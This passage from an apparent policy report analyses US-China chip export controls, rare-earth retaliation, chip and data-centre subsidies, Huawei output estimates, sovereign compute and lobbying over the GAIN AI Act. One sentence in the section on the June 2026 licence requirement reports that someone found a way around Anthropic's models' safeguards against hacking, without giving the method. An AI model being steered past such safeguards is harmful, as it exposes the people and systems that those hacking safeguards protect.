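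Many of the measures did little damage. American law already bars Lockheed Martin and Raytheon from selling weapons to China, and the procurement ban spared American-owned companies in China. MP Materials and USA Rare Earth said they had largely stopped using Chinese equipment and materials. Their shares rose by as much as 3.7% and 5.8% respectively after the announcement, perhaps because investors expected more American support. Hu Xinyue, an analyst in Singapore, pointed out that Beijing had left Nvidia and the other big chipmakers alone. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society took the measures more seriously. She told Seth (2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*) that they showed how fragile the truce was.

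The listings did not get Alibaba, Baidu or BYD off the Pentagon's list. China may have meant them more to discourage further designations and to show American rare-earth companies that it was watching their progress.

China's next listings, in July, targeted Europe and were unrelated to chips. On 23 July, the EU included 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong in a package of sanctions against Russia. The next day, China put 14 EU entities on its export control list. A ministry spokesperson cited the sanctions when asked about the timing, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай включи 14 субекта от Европейския съюз в списъка за експортен контрол* (2026).

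On 5 August Beijing ordered strict case-by-case reviews of drone exports to the United States, put seven American entities on its countermeasures list and began a national security investigation of imported printers and copiers that contain foreign software. *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying the measures were a response to actions by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. The ministry described them as "generally restrained" and said more would follow if Washington introduced new restrictions.

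The motive for China's robot controls is less certain. On 30 November it announced that exports of certain legged robots, their joints and their software would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls this a tit-for-tat move after the American communications regulator restricted some foreign-made robots in July. But in the statement reported in Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the Chinese ministry cited military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal and did not mention the American measure. China makes almost all the world's humanoid robots, so it might have wanted such controls anyway.

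### From the November rule to early December

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September 2026. Just before the meeting, Bessent announced that the truce would continue from 10 November to 10 January 2027. Washington had considered three to six months, and Beijing wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року* (2026). The two governments also agreed to discuss lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and better communication about AI risks. Bessent said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but not enough other farm goods.

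The United States released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, three days before the US and Chinese leaders next met, in Shenzhen. The next day, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on it, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The meeting was friendly, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

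Beijing could then have retaliated by simply letting its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension by two months.

The extension came a day after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from Trump. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, said in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Beijing saw Huang's return as a huge victory, though he thought the extension had probably been planned earlier. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was trying to keep the AI dispute from damaging the truce while remaining able to escalate if the next chip measure went further. A leadership congress due in 2027 also gives Xi a domestic reason for caution.

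Tensions have since risen over other matters. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* describes the tariff as consistent with the existing agreement but says it could double if talks collapse. On 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry again complained about the remote-access rule, but by then it had not announced any measure that it described as a response. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

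| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 rare-earth licences | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
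| US rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists 11 January as the new start date for China's rules on foreign-made goods. If the truce lapses, the Affiliates Rule and the 0.1% test could therefore return at almost the same time.

### What Beijing gained

Retaliation has worked best against new American measures. It helped China get the restriction on design software lifted within about six weeks and the halt to H20 sales lifted within about three months. The Affiliates Rule was suspended after about six weeks and remains so. All three reversals came when magnets were scarce or about to become scarce, and American officials openly linked the H20 decision to rare earths.

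China has found it much harder to get older controls relaxed. The 2023 performance limits and the December 2024 controls on HBM are still in place. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the HBM controls relaxed as part of a trade deal. Instead, at Busan, Beijing suspended its response to the December 2024 controls while Washington kept the controls in place.

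The H200 decision is harder to credit to retaliation. It came less than six weeks after Busan, and Trump said he had told Xi about it. But he justified it as a way to keep American companies ahead, and neither government presented it as an exchange for minerals. Nvidia had also been lobbying hard for permission to sell in China. If Beijing secured the decision by threatening the supply of magnets, it gained little immediate benefit, since it then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

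The threat of retaliation may also have prevented some American controls. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had been told to avoid tough new measures that could upset the trade talks. Any such effect had weakened by November 2026, when the administration published the remote-access rule while the truce was still in force. Both governments let their ministries impose limited measures while their leaders protect the overall relationship.

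China has obtained pauses and narrow reversals, mostly in exchange for suspending its own measures, and either side can reimpose the measures it has eased. This fits Drezner's argument that rivals who expect further disputes win only small concessions from each other.

### Coercion and jurisdiction

Beijing objects to both the effects and the reach of the American controls. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's technology industry. He also calls the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law to control people in another. When a Malaysian data centre rents computing power to a Chinese company, neither party need be American and no goods cross a border.

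Washington replies that the chips contain American technology and that the seller accepted conditions on their use. BIS (2026) says the rule stops companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on shipping chips to China. If training a model on a thousand chips in Shanghai is a security risk, training it on the same chips in Johor poses much the same risk.

That reply is persuasive about the loophole but doesn't settle who has the right to close it. European governments have made the same objection to American controls since the pipeline dispute of 1982, and now make it about ASML. Bessent's description of the H20 restriction as a negotiating chip also helps Beijing's case.

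China's own rules weaken its objection. The 0.1% test would apply Chinese law to a motor sold by a Japanese company to an American one, and the June listings bind people in every country. On 30 November three American departments warned companies that six Chinese decrees could expose them to greater risks for obeying American law. The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports that the departments also accused Beijing in the advisory of having "weaponised" rare earths. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) reports the reply from China's commerce ministry, which said the decrees were defensive and aimed at no particular country. Both governments now claim authority over foreign goods based on what they contain, so they mostly disagree about whose reasons are legitimate.

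### The costs of using minerals as a weapon

Halting exports also hurts Chinese companies. Magnet makers lost foreign sales in the spring of 2025, and Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2% after the robot announcement. These losses are small for the Chinese economy, and Beijing can limit them by approving civilian orders while refusing military ones. The more lasting harm is that foreign governments become willing to pay for other suppliers.

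The cost formula used earlier for chips shows what countries could gain by depending less on China for magnets. With σ at 3, if Chinese companies supplied 95% of a country's magnets and then stopped, the country's effective cost would rise by 347%. If China's share were 60%, the rise would be 58%. In June 2026 the G7 countries pledged to reduce their imports of rare earths and magnets from any single country to less than 60% by 2030. Meeting that target would remove most of the damage, even though China would remain the largest supplier. The calculation probably understates the harm in the first months of a cut-off, when buyers have few substitutes and other producers can't expand quickly.

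The United States has begun to build its own supply of rare earths. The Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials in 2025, became its largest shareholder and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output. The guarantee helps protect MP because Chinese producers could drive prices below what a new competitor needs to survive. MP's Californian mine already provides more than 10% of the world's rare earths. The government also took a 10% stake in USA Rare Earth, which plans to open a magnet plant in Oklahoma late in 2026 and a mine in Texas in 2028.

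Western countries need refineries and magnet factories as well as mines, and SFA (Oxford), a consultancy on metals markets, expects them to take years to build enough capacity. The Californian deposit contains mostly light rare earths, while the April 2025 controls cover medium and heavy ones, such as the dysprosium and terbium that keep magnets working at high temperatures. Far fewer companies outside China can separate medium and heavy rare earths than light ones. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said in September that Beijing could accept a short truce because the United States would not end its dependence in two months.

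Japan has been trying to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when China restricted supplies during a dispute over islands. It paid for stockpiles, recycling and a stake in the Australian producer Lynas, and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to roughly 60% over the following decade. When China again tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, the controls still affected Japanese supply chains.

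Beijing is looking for other products it could restrict. In June, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences listed 63 areas of technology in which China has an advantage, as candidates for future export controls. But China's position in minerals is likely to weaken as new plants open towards 2030. Beijing therefore has a reason to seek lasting concessions before then, and Washington has a reason to keep extending the truce.

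## Subsidising chips and data centres at home

Governments pay for chip factories, memory plants and data centres at home so that foreign governments have less to withhold. These subsidies serve the same purpose as the Pentagon's stake in MP Materials, but on a much larger scale. Some of the money goes to companies that make chips and some to companies that use them, and a country can become good at one while still depending on foreigners for the other.

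### What public money buys and how soon

| What governments pay for | Usual wait for results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory | Four years or more | TSMC announced its Arizona site in May 2020 and began production there in late 2024 |
| Memory factory | Four to five years | Micron began its Idaho project in 2022 and planned its first output for 2027 |
| Data centre | One to two years, if power is available | Work at Stargate's Abilene site began in mid-2024, and its first buildings were running by September 2025 |
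| Cheaper electricity | The next bill for a discount, years for a new power station | Discounts in several Chinese provinces |
| Computing time for researchers | Weeks or months, if existing data centres have room | India's subsidised GPU rental |

A government worried about the next two years gets more from subsidising data centres and computing time than from subsidising chip factories, though it usually has to fill the data centres with foreign chips. Factory subsidies protect against a cut-off in chip supplies in the 2030s.

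### The American programme

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, about $13 billion for research and training, and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories. The largest grants went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron (about $6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion).

The tax credit can be worth more than the grant. TSMC planned to spend $65 billion in Arizona when it won its award, so the grant covered about 10% of the cost. If all that spending had qualified, the credit would have added another $16 billion. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% for factories that enter service from 2026. Under that law, a project must start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify.

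The Trump administration has preferred shares to grants. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money the company had been awarded but not yet received. In return, it dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already been paid. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise, but the government gave up some of its power to make Intel meet its commitments. The administration later agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing light sources for EUV machines.

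Results so far are strongest in processors. TSMC's first Arizona factory produced its first Blackwell silicon in October 2025, and Intel began making its most advanced chips there in Arizona the same year. But TSMC still had to send the Blackwell silicon to Taiwan to be joined to its memory. Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona and SK Hynix's HBM plant in Indiana were due to start in 2028, and Intel has delayed its Ohio factories to the 2030s. If Taiwan stopped exporting in 2026, the United States could make some of the silicon for its AI chips but would struggle to finish them.

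Congress may also restrict what equipment subsidised factories use. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) supports the Chip EQUIP Act, which is meant to keep tools made by "foreign entities of concern" out of those factories.

Washington spends much less on using chips than on making them, because private companies are already buying as many as they can get. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than seven times the CHIPS Act's manufacturing fund. Public support is mostly tax relief. Companies can deduct the full cost of servers in the year they start using them, and many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. A small federal pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, gives academics computing time they could not otherwise afford.

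### The Chinese programme

China's main source of money for chipmaking is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $95 billion in total. It buys shares instead of making grants, and its holdings include SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory maker CXMT. Local governments add their own money. Hefei helped to found CXMT, and Shenzhen has backed factories linked to Huawei. Some of this local money has been wasted, for example on HSMC, a project in Wuhan that collapsed without producing any of the advanced chips it had promised.

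CXMT now needs less help. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that the company made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. It listed its shares in Shanghai in July. It has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month, and its planned expansion could take the total past 600,000. Most of the profit comes from ordinary memory, which is scarce worldwide and easier to make than HBM, so CXMT has little commercial reason to move wafers to HBM unless the state or Huawei presses it to.

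Beijing also supports demand. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Some cities give smaller companies vouchers for computing time. Reuters reported the same month that new state-funded data centres had to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

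The electricity discount offsets the lower energy efficiency of Huawei's systems. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) finds that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 chips, uses 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers for the same amount of computing. The paper puts electricity at about 10% of the cost of a B300 cluster. Other things being equal, using 2.5 times as much electricity would raise the total cost by 15%. If that electricity were half price, the increase would be only 2.5%.

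These policies have changed what Chinese companies buy. According to figures from the research firm IDC in Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), Nvidia supplied 55% of the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025. Chinese makers supplied 41%, including 812,000 cards from Huawei and 265,000 from Alibaba's chip company. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026. Both sets of figures leave out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, so they overstate how far Chinese developers have moved away from Nvidia.

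### How many AI chips China makes

Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents and US production at 6.89 million. The US figure includes all chips designed by American companies, though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

The American figure starts from Nvidia's revenue. The Institute for Progress used it to estimate Nvidia's 2025 sales and assumed that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which implies 4.34 million B300-equivalents of new production. Nvidia was using about 63% of TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, and other American designers were using almost all the rest:

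4.34 million ÷ 0.63 ≈ 6.89 million

The two ends of the Huawei range come from different sources. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expected output to fall to 62,000 because of manufacturing bottlenecks. Bloomberg's reporting supports the high end of 160,000. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. A 910C contains two dies and counts as about a fifth of a B300, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, or about 160,000 B300-equivalents. This figure assumes that Huawei can get memory for every die.

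Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tests a deliberately generous case of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. That case now looks less extreme. It assumed 800,000 chips for 2025, which the Council called double the highest public estimate, but IDC later counted 812,000 shipped.

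The table uses TPP to make all these figures comparable, counting a B300 as about 3.8 H100s. The Council's figure also assumes the same average performance per chip as Epoch AI's estimate.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | B300-equivalents | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, as cited by the Institute for Progress | Not given | 62,000 | 235,000 |
| Bloomberg, as cited by the Institute for Progress | 800,000 | 160,000 | 610,000 |
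| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 230,000 | 880,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2 million | 310,000 | 1.2 million |

Most of the disagreement is about memory. The Institute for Progress calculated that China's own HBM production in 2026 could supply only 275,000 910Cs, or 55,000 B300-equivalents, which is close to the low estimate. Epoch AI adds three other sources:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM
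- 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

That leaves 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. The 950PR makes the largest difference. Without it, Epoch AI's total would be about 500,000 H100e, inside the Institute for Progress range. The chip suits the early stage of inference, when a model processes the prompt. But its memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s is less than half the H100's, so it generates answers slowly. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

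SMIC may have enough capacity to make up for the low yield (the share of dies that work) of Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress cites yields of 5% to 20% for these chips, against a likely 60% to 80% for Blackwell. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and estimates that Ascend production needs 20,000 at most. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of the size used in the 950. At a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 3.4 million two-die chips a year, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. At 5%, they would be enough for only 840,000, and yield would be a serious limit.

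Huawei shipped about 507,000 AI chips in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, and about 800,000 in 2025. These figures are weak evidence of what Chinese factories could make, because Huawei obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress noted that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained a TSMC die and Korean memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out in 2026, so output in 2027 should be a better test of China's own industry.

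The size of the American lead also depends on the numerical precision used to measure it. Blackwell chips are much faster with 4-bit calculations, which most developers did not yet use for training in 2025. IFP's paper on the H200 estimated the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 at 49 times with 4-bit arithmetic and 21 times with 8-bit, assuming no exports or smuggling.

### Huawei's latest schedule

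In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next generation of AI chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the Ascend 960DT and the third for the 960PR. The 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029 respectively. The 960DT is three quarters ahead of the previous plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Its 8-bit speed is 2 petaflops, about the same as one Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's Rubin reaches 17.5 petaflops. The 960DT's memory bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s is higher than that of Nvidia's B200.

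Launching the 960DT earlier may not give China more compute in 2027. The chip needs 288 gigabytes of fast memory, while the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026 needs 96. One 960DT therefore uses as much memory as three 950DTs, but is only twice as fast as one 950DT. If memory supply still limits production, switching to the new chip would cut the total 8-bit compute Huawei can produce by a third. Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips for the Chinese market.

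As of late November, no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware, although CXMT was reportedly doing early production runs of HBM3E, the type used in the H200. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. If CXMT is behind schedule, even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be too high for 2026.

### How controls help subsidies and limit them

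Export controls give Huawei a captive market, and Beijing's purchasing rules enlarge it by keeping out some of the chips that Washington allows. Chinese developers have also begun to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips in 2025, even with Huawei's engineers on site, but in November 2026 it released inference software adapted to the Ascend 950DT. These developments don't show how much of the switch the controls caused and how much Beijing wanted anyway.

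A captive market raises output only if the factories can expand. While high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is short, purchasing rules and electricity discounts mostly decide who gets the chips and let Huawei charge more for them. Inc. Russia, citing Reuters, reports that the memory shortage has pushed the price of Huawei's 950DT above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed $20,000. At that price, a $40,000 Nvidia B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar as a 950DT, and at the new price it does more than six times as much. A Chinese buyer who pays a smuggler 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for a B300 still gets three to four times as much computing per dollar as from a 950DT.

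Subsidies for memory production attack the real bottleneck, but they take longer. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two parts:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

For 2026 that is 73 × 2.7, or almost 200. For 2028 Epoch AI expects 11 × 9, or about 100. The first factor falls because Chinese investment should greatly reduce the shortage of HBM, while the second rises because Nvidia will by then get far more computing out of each gigabyte. Better Huawei processors would require either ways of packing more silicon into each chip or denser transistors, which SMIC can't make at a reasonable cost without EUV machines. Only ASML makes those machines, and China can't quickly replace them by spending more.

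SMIC is expanding anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, a fivefold increase over two years. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis' estimate for the end of 2025, so outsiders disagree even about current capacity. Huawei is also adding two factories of its own.

In an optimistic case for China, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2026. An American official who cares about a relative lead could be satisfied with that, but one who fears what China could do with a given amount of compute would have to assume that the controls had delayed China by only a few years.

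### Countries that buy their own compute

Governments outside the United States and China subsidise both chipmaking and computing power, but their chipmaking programmes rarely aim at complete independence. Japan promised more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by 2030. It has helped pay for TSMC's factory in Kumamoto and for Rapidus, a domestic start-up that plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The EU's auditors expected the share to reach only 11.7%, and Intel cancelled a German factory for which the German government had offered almost €10 billion. India set aside about $10 billion and offers to pay up to half the cost of a chip factory.

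Buying computing power is faster, and the amounts are easier to compare:

| Buyer | Budget or plan | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", announced in 2025 | About 100,000 per site |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, about $1.25 billion over five years from 2024 | About 38,000 by late 2025, rented out at subsidised prices |
| Japan | 72.5 billion yen ($470 million) for five cloud companies in April 2024, plus public supercomputers | 6,128 H200s in the public ABCI 3.0 system |
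| South Korea | 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) in 2025 | About 13,000, with a plan for 50,000 in public hands |
| Saudi Arabia | State-owned company Humain | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, announced in November 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | Licence for the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Blackwells in November 2025 |

Most of these purchases are small by the standards of American companies. South Korea's 13,000 chips, mostly B200s, come to about 26,000 H100e, or roughly 0.1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The chips matter more to the universities and start-ups that get to use them. Five European gigafactories filled with B300s would hold about 1.1 million H100e, enough to train a large model. The Gulf states have cheap energy and capital, and hope to rent computing power to the rest of the world as well as meet their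 own needs.

Nearly all of these chips are American designs, so the buyers still depend on Washington for the next generation. But owning the chips gives them time, because installed chips keep working after Washington refuses a licence, whereas a foreign company can cut off a rented chip or model in minutes.

### The licence requirement on AI models

Access to a model can end quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter reportedly came after someone found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.

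Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. The department ended the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and foreign customers got Fable back the next day.

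The requirement's legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export control law. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a chatbot user receives answers, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter covered the models themselves and identified no controlled output. BIS had previously said that potential access to technology was not enough to count as a release. Because the department withdrew the requirement after 18 days, its legality remains unsettled.

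Whatever the legal position, the episode showed other governments the risk of relying on foreign AI models. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that Europeans could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the episode to satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. India, South Korea and the EU had started their programmes before the June requirement, but it gave supporters of those programmes a concrete example of the risk.

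A national data centre would not have restored access to Mythos or Fable, because Anthropic does not give customers the weights. To be protected, a country also needs a model it can run itself. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can afford to train one at the frontier, since the cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that smaller countries secure enough computing power to run models, share larger projects with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing could stop the release of future versions but could not switch off copies already running in other countries.

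## What cloud providers, chipmakers and AI developers lobby for

Governments take advice on chip controls from the companies affected, which want different things. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft and Amazon buy them and rent them out, and Anthropic needs computing power to compete with Chinese developers. All of them appeal to national security, so their stated reasons rarely explain why they disagree. The exemptions a company asks for and a rule's likely effect on the company's sales, costs and competition usually explain more.

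In June 2026 several companies that sell location checks wrote in support of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require such checks on advanced chips. One of them was GeoComply, which helps Amazon Prime Video and the BBC restrict their services to approved places. Its chief executive, Kip Levin, said that smuggling was eroding the export controls, NBC News reported. Levin had a point about smuggling, but the bill could also create a new market for GeoComply, which is a reason to check his argument.

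### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Nvidia and two of its largest customers took opposite sides on the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Its main sponsors, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, wanted American buyers to have first claim on advanced chips that would otherwise go to China or about two dozen other "countries of concern".

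The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the version introduced in early November, sets out the procedure. Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to Tencent:

1. Nvidia would publish a notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
2. If an American buyer wanted some or all of them, Nvidia would have to give it preference, as long as the buyer took material steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
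3. Nvidia would certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the H20 or a comparable chip. It would also certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog, or reducing critical production capacity for American buyers, over the next 12 months.
4. Nvidia would certify that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

BIS would have to refuse any application without these certifications. An American buyer who asked on the last day could delay the sale for about six weeks and then drop out.

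The bill also exempted American companies that BIS designated as "trusted" from the usual licences when they sent chips to their own data centres in any country outside the list of concern. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, meet security standards and pass annual checks. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company.

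These terms were attractive to Microsoft. It needed American licences for the chips in its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, for example, which the exemption could have made unnecessary. The requirement to keep half its computing power at home would have constrained it little. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already said in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published that February, that a solid majority of the company's computing power would remain in the United States. Another clause excluded chips that a company designs and makes exclusively for its own use from the first-claim procedure, which suited cloud companies with their own chip designs.

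An earlier version, which Banks and Warren filed as an amendment on 2 September, did not contain the exemption (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). It required export licences for most of the world outside a group of listed partner countries, and declared that BIS should deny licences for the most powerful chips, including any with a TPP of 4,800 or more. By the end of October, a draft from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) included the exemption, and two weeks later the press reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill.

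The chip industry also objected to the September text. The head of the Semiconductor Industry Association listed its objections in a letter to congressional leaders (Neuffer, 2025), and the November version dealt with most of them.

| Objection in September | Text in November |
|---|---|
| Any American could block an export indefinitely by showing interest in the chips | The buyer must take material steps towards the purchase within 15 business days |
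| Ordinary production time could count as a backlog | A backlog exists only if the seller can't meet normal delivery times |
| Sellers would have to publish confidential business information | Sellers need not disclose customers, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices |
| The rule would cover chips for gaming consoles | It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
| It would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries | It requires licences only for buyers located in, or owned from, countries of concern |

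Nvidia kept lobbying against the bill anyway, which suggests that it cared more about losing Chinese sales than about the drafting.

### Who supported it

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the companies' positions in mid-November, as summarised in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). The table's right-hand column is inferred from the bill and each company's business.

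| Company | Position | What it stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | For, publicly | First claim on chips and fewer licences for data centres abroad |
| Amazon | For, according to what its cloud unit told Senate staff in private | The same |
| Anthropic | For | More compute at home and less for Chinese competitors |
| Google and Meta | No position | A share in the first claim, though Google relies partly on chips of its own design |
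| Nvidia | Against | Delayed or lost sales to China |

According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025), the three supporters favoured the exemption for trusted companies. Amazon supported the bill privately, which had an obvious advantage for a company that buys many of its chips from Nvidia. But its position is harder to examine because it published no argument for it.

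Supporters outside the industry presented the bill as help for small buyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, and the conservative think tank American Compass wrote to the Senate that shortages pushed start-ups and universities to the back of the queue. The bill would let American customers buy first and allow exports only if they did not lengthen those customers' wait. The groups argued that this would also protect the American lead in AI, because chips for China use the same memory and packaging lines as chips for Americans.

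The bill would have helped small buyers less than this suggests. They could have asked for part of a shipment, but the bill barred officials from choosing between American buyers. If Microsoft and a university had both wanted the same H20s, the university would have had no priority. The exemption for trusted companies would also have been most useful to those with large data centres abroad.

### Was there a shortage?

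The critics mainly objected that the bill addressed a problem nobody had shown to exist. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes Nvidia as saying it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. It also cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

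Nvidia's Jensen Huang seemed to contradict this on an earnings call on 27 August, when he said that everything was sold out, including the H100 and H200. Americans for Responsible Innovation built its case around this quotation. Nvidia then explained that cloud companies had rented out all the H100s and H200s they had online, but that it could still fill new orders without delay. Both statements can be true, because a start-up trying to rent chips that week might have found none, while a company with the money and space to house them could have bought them.

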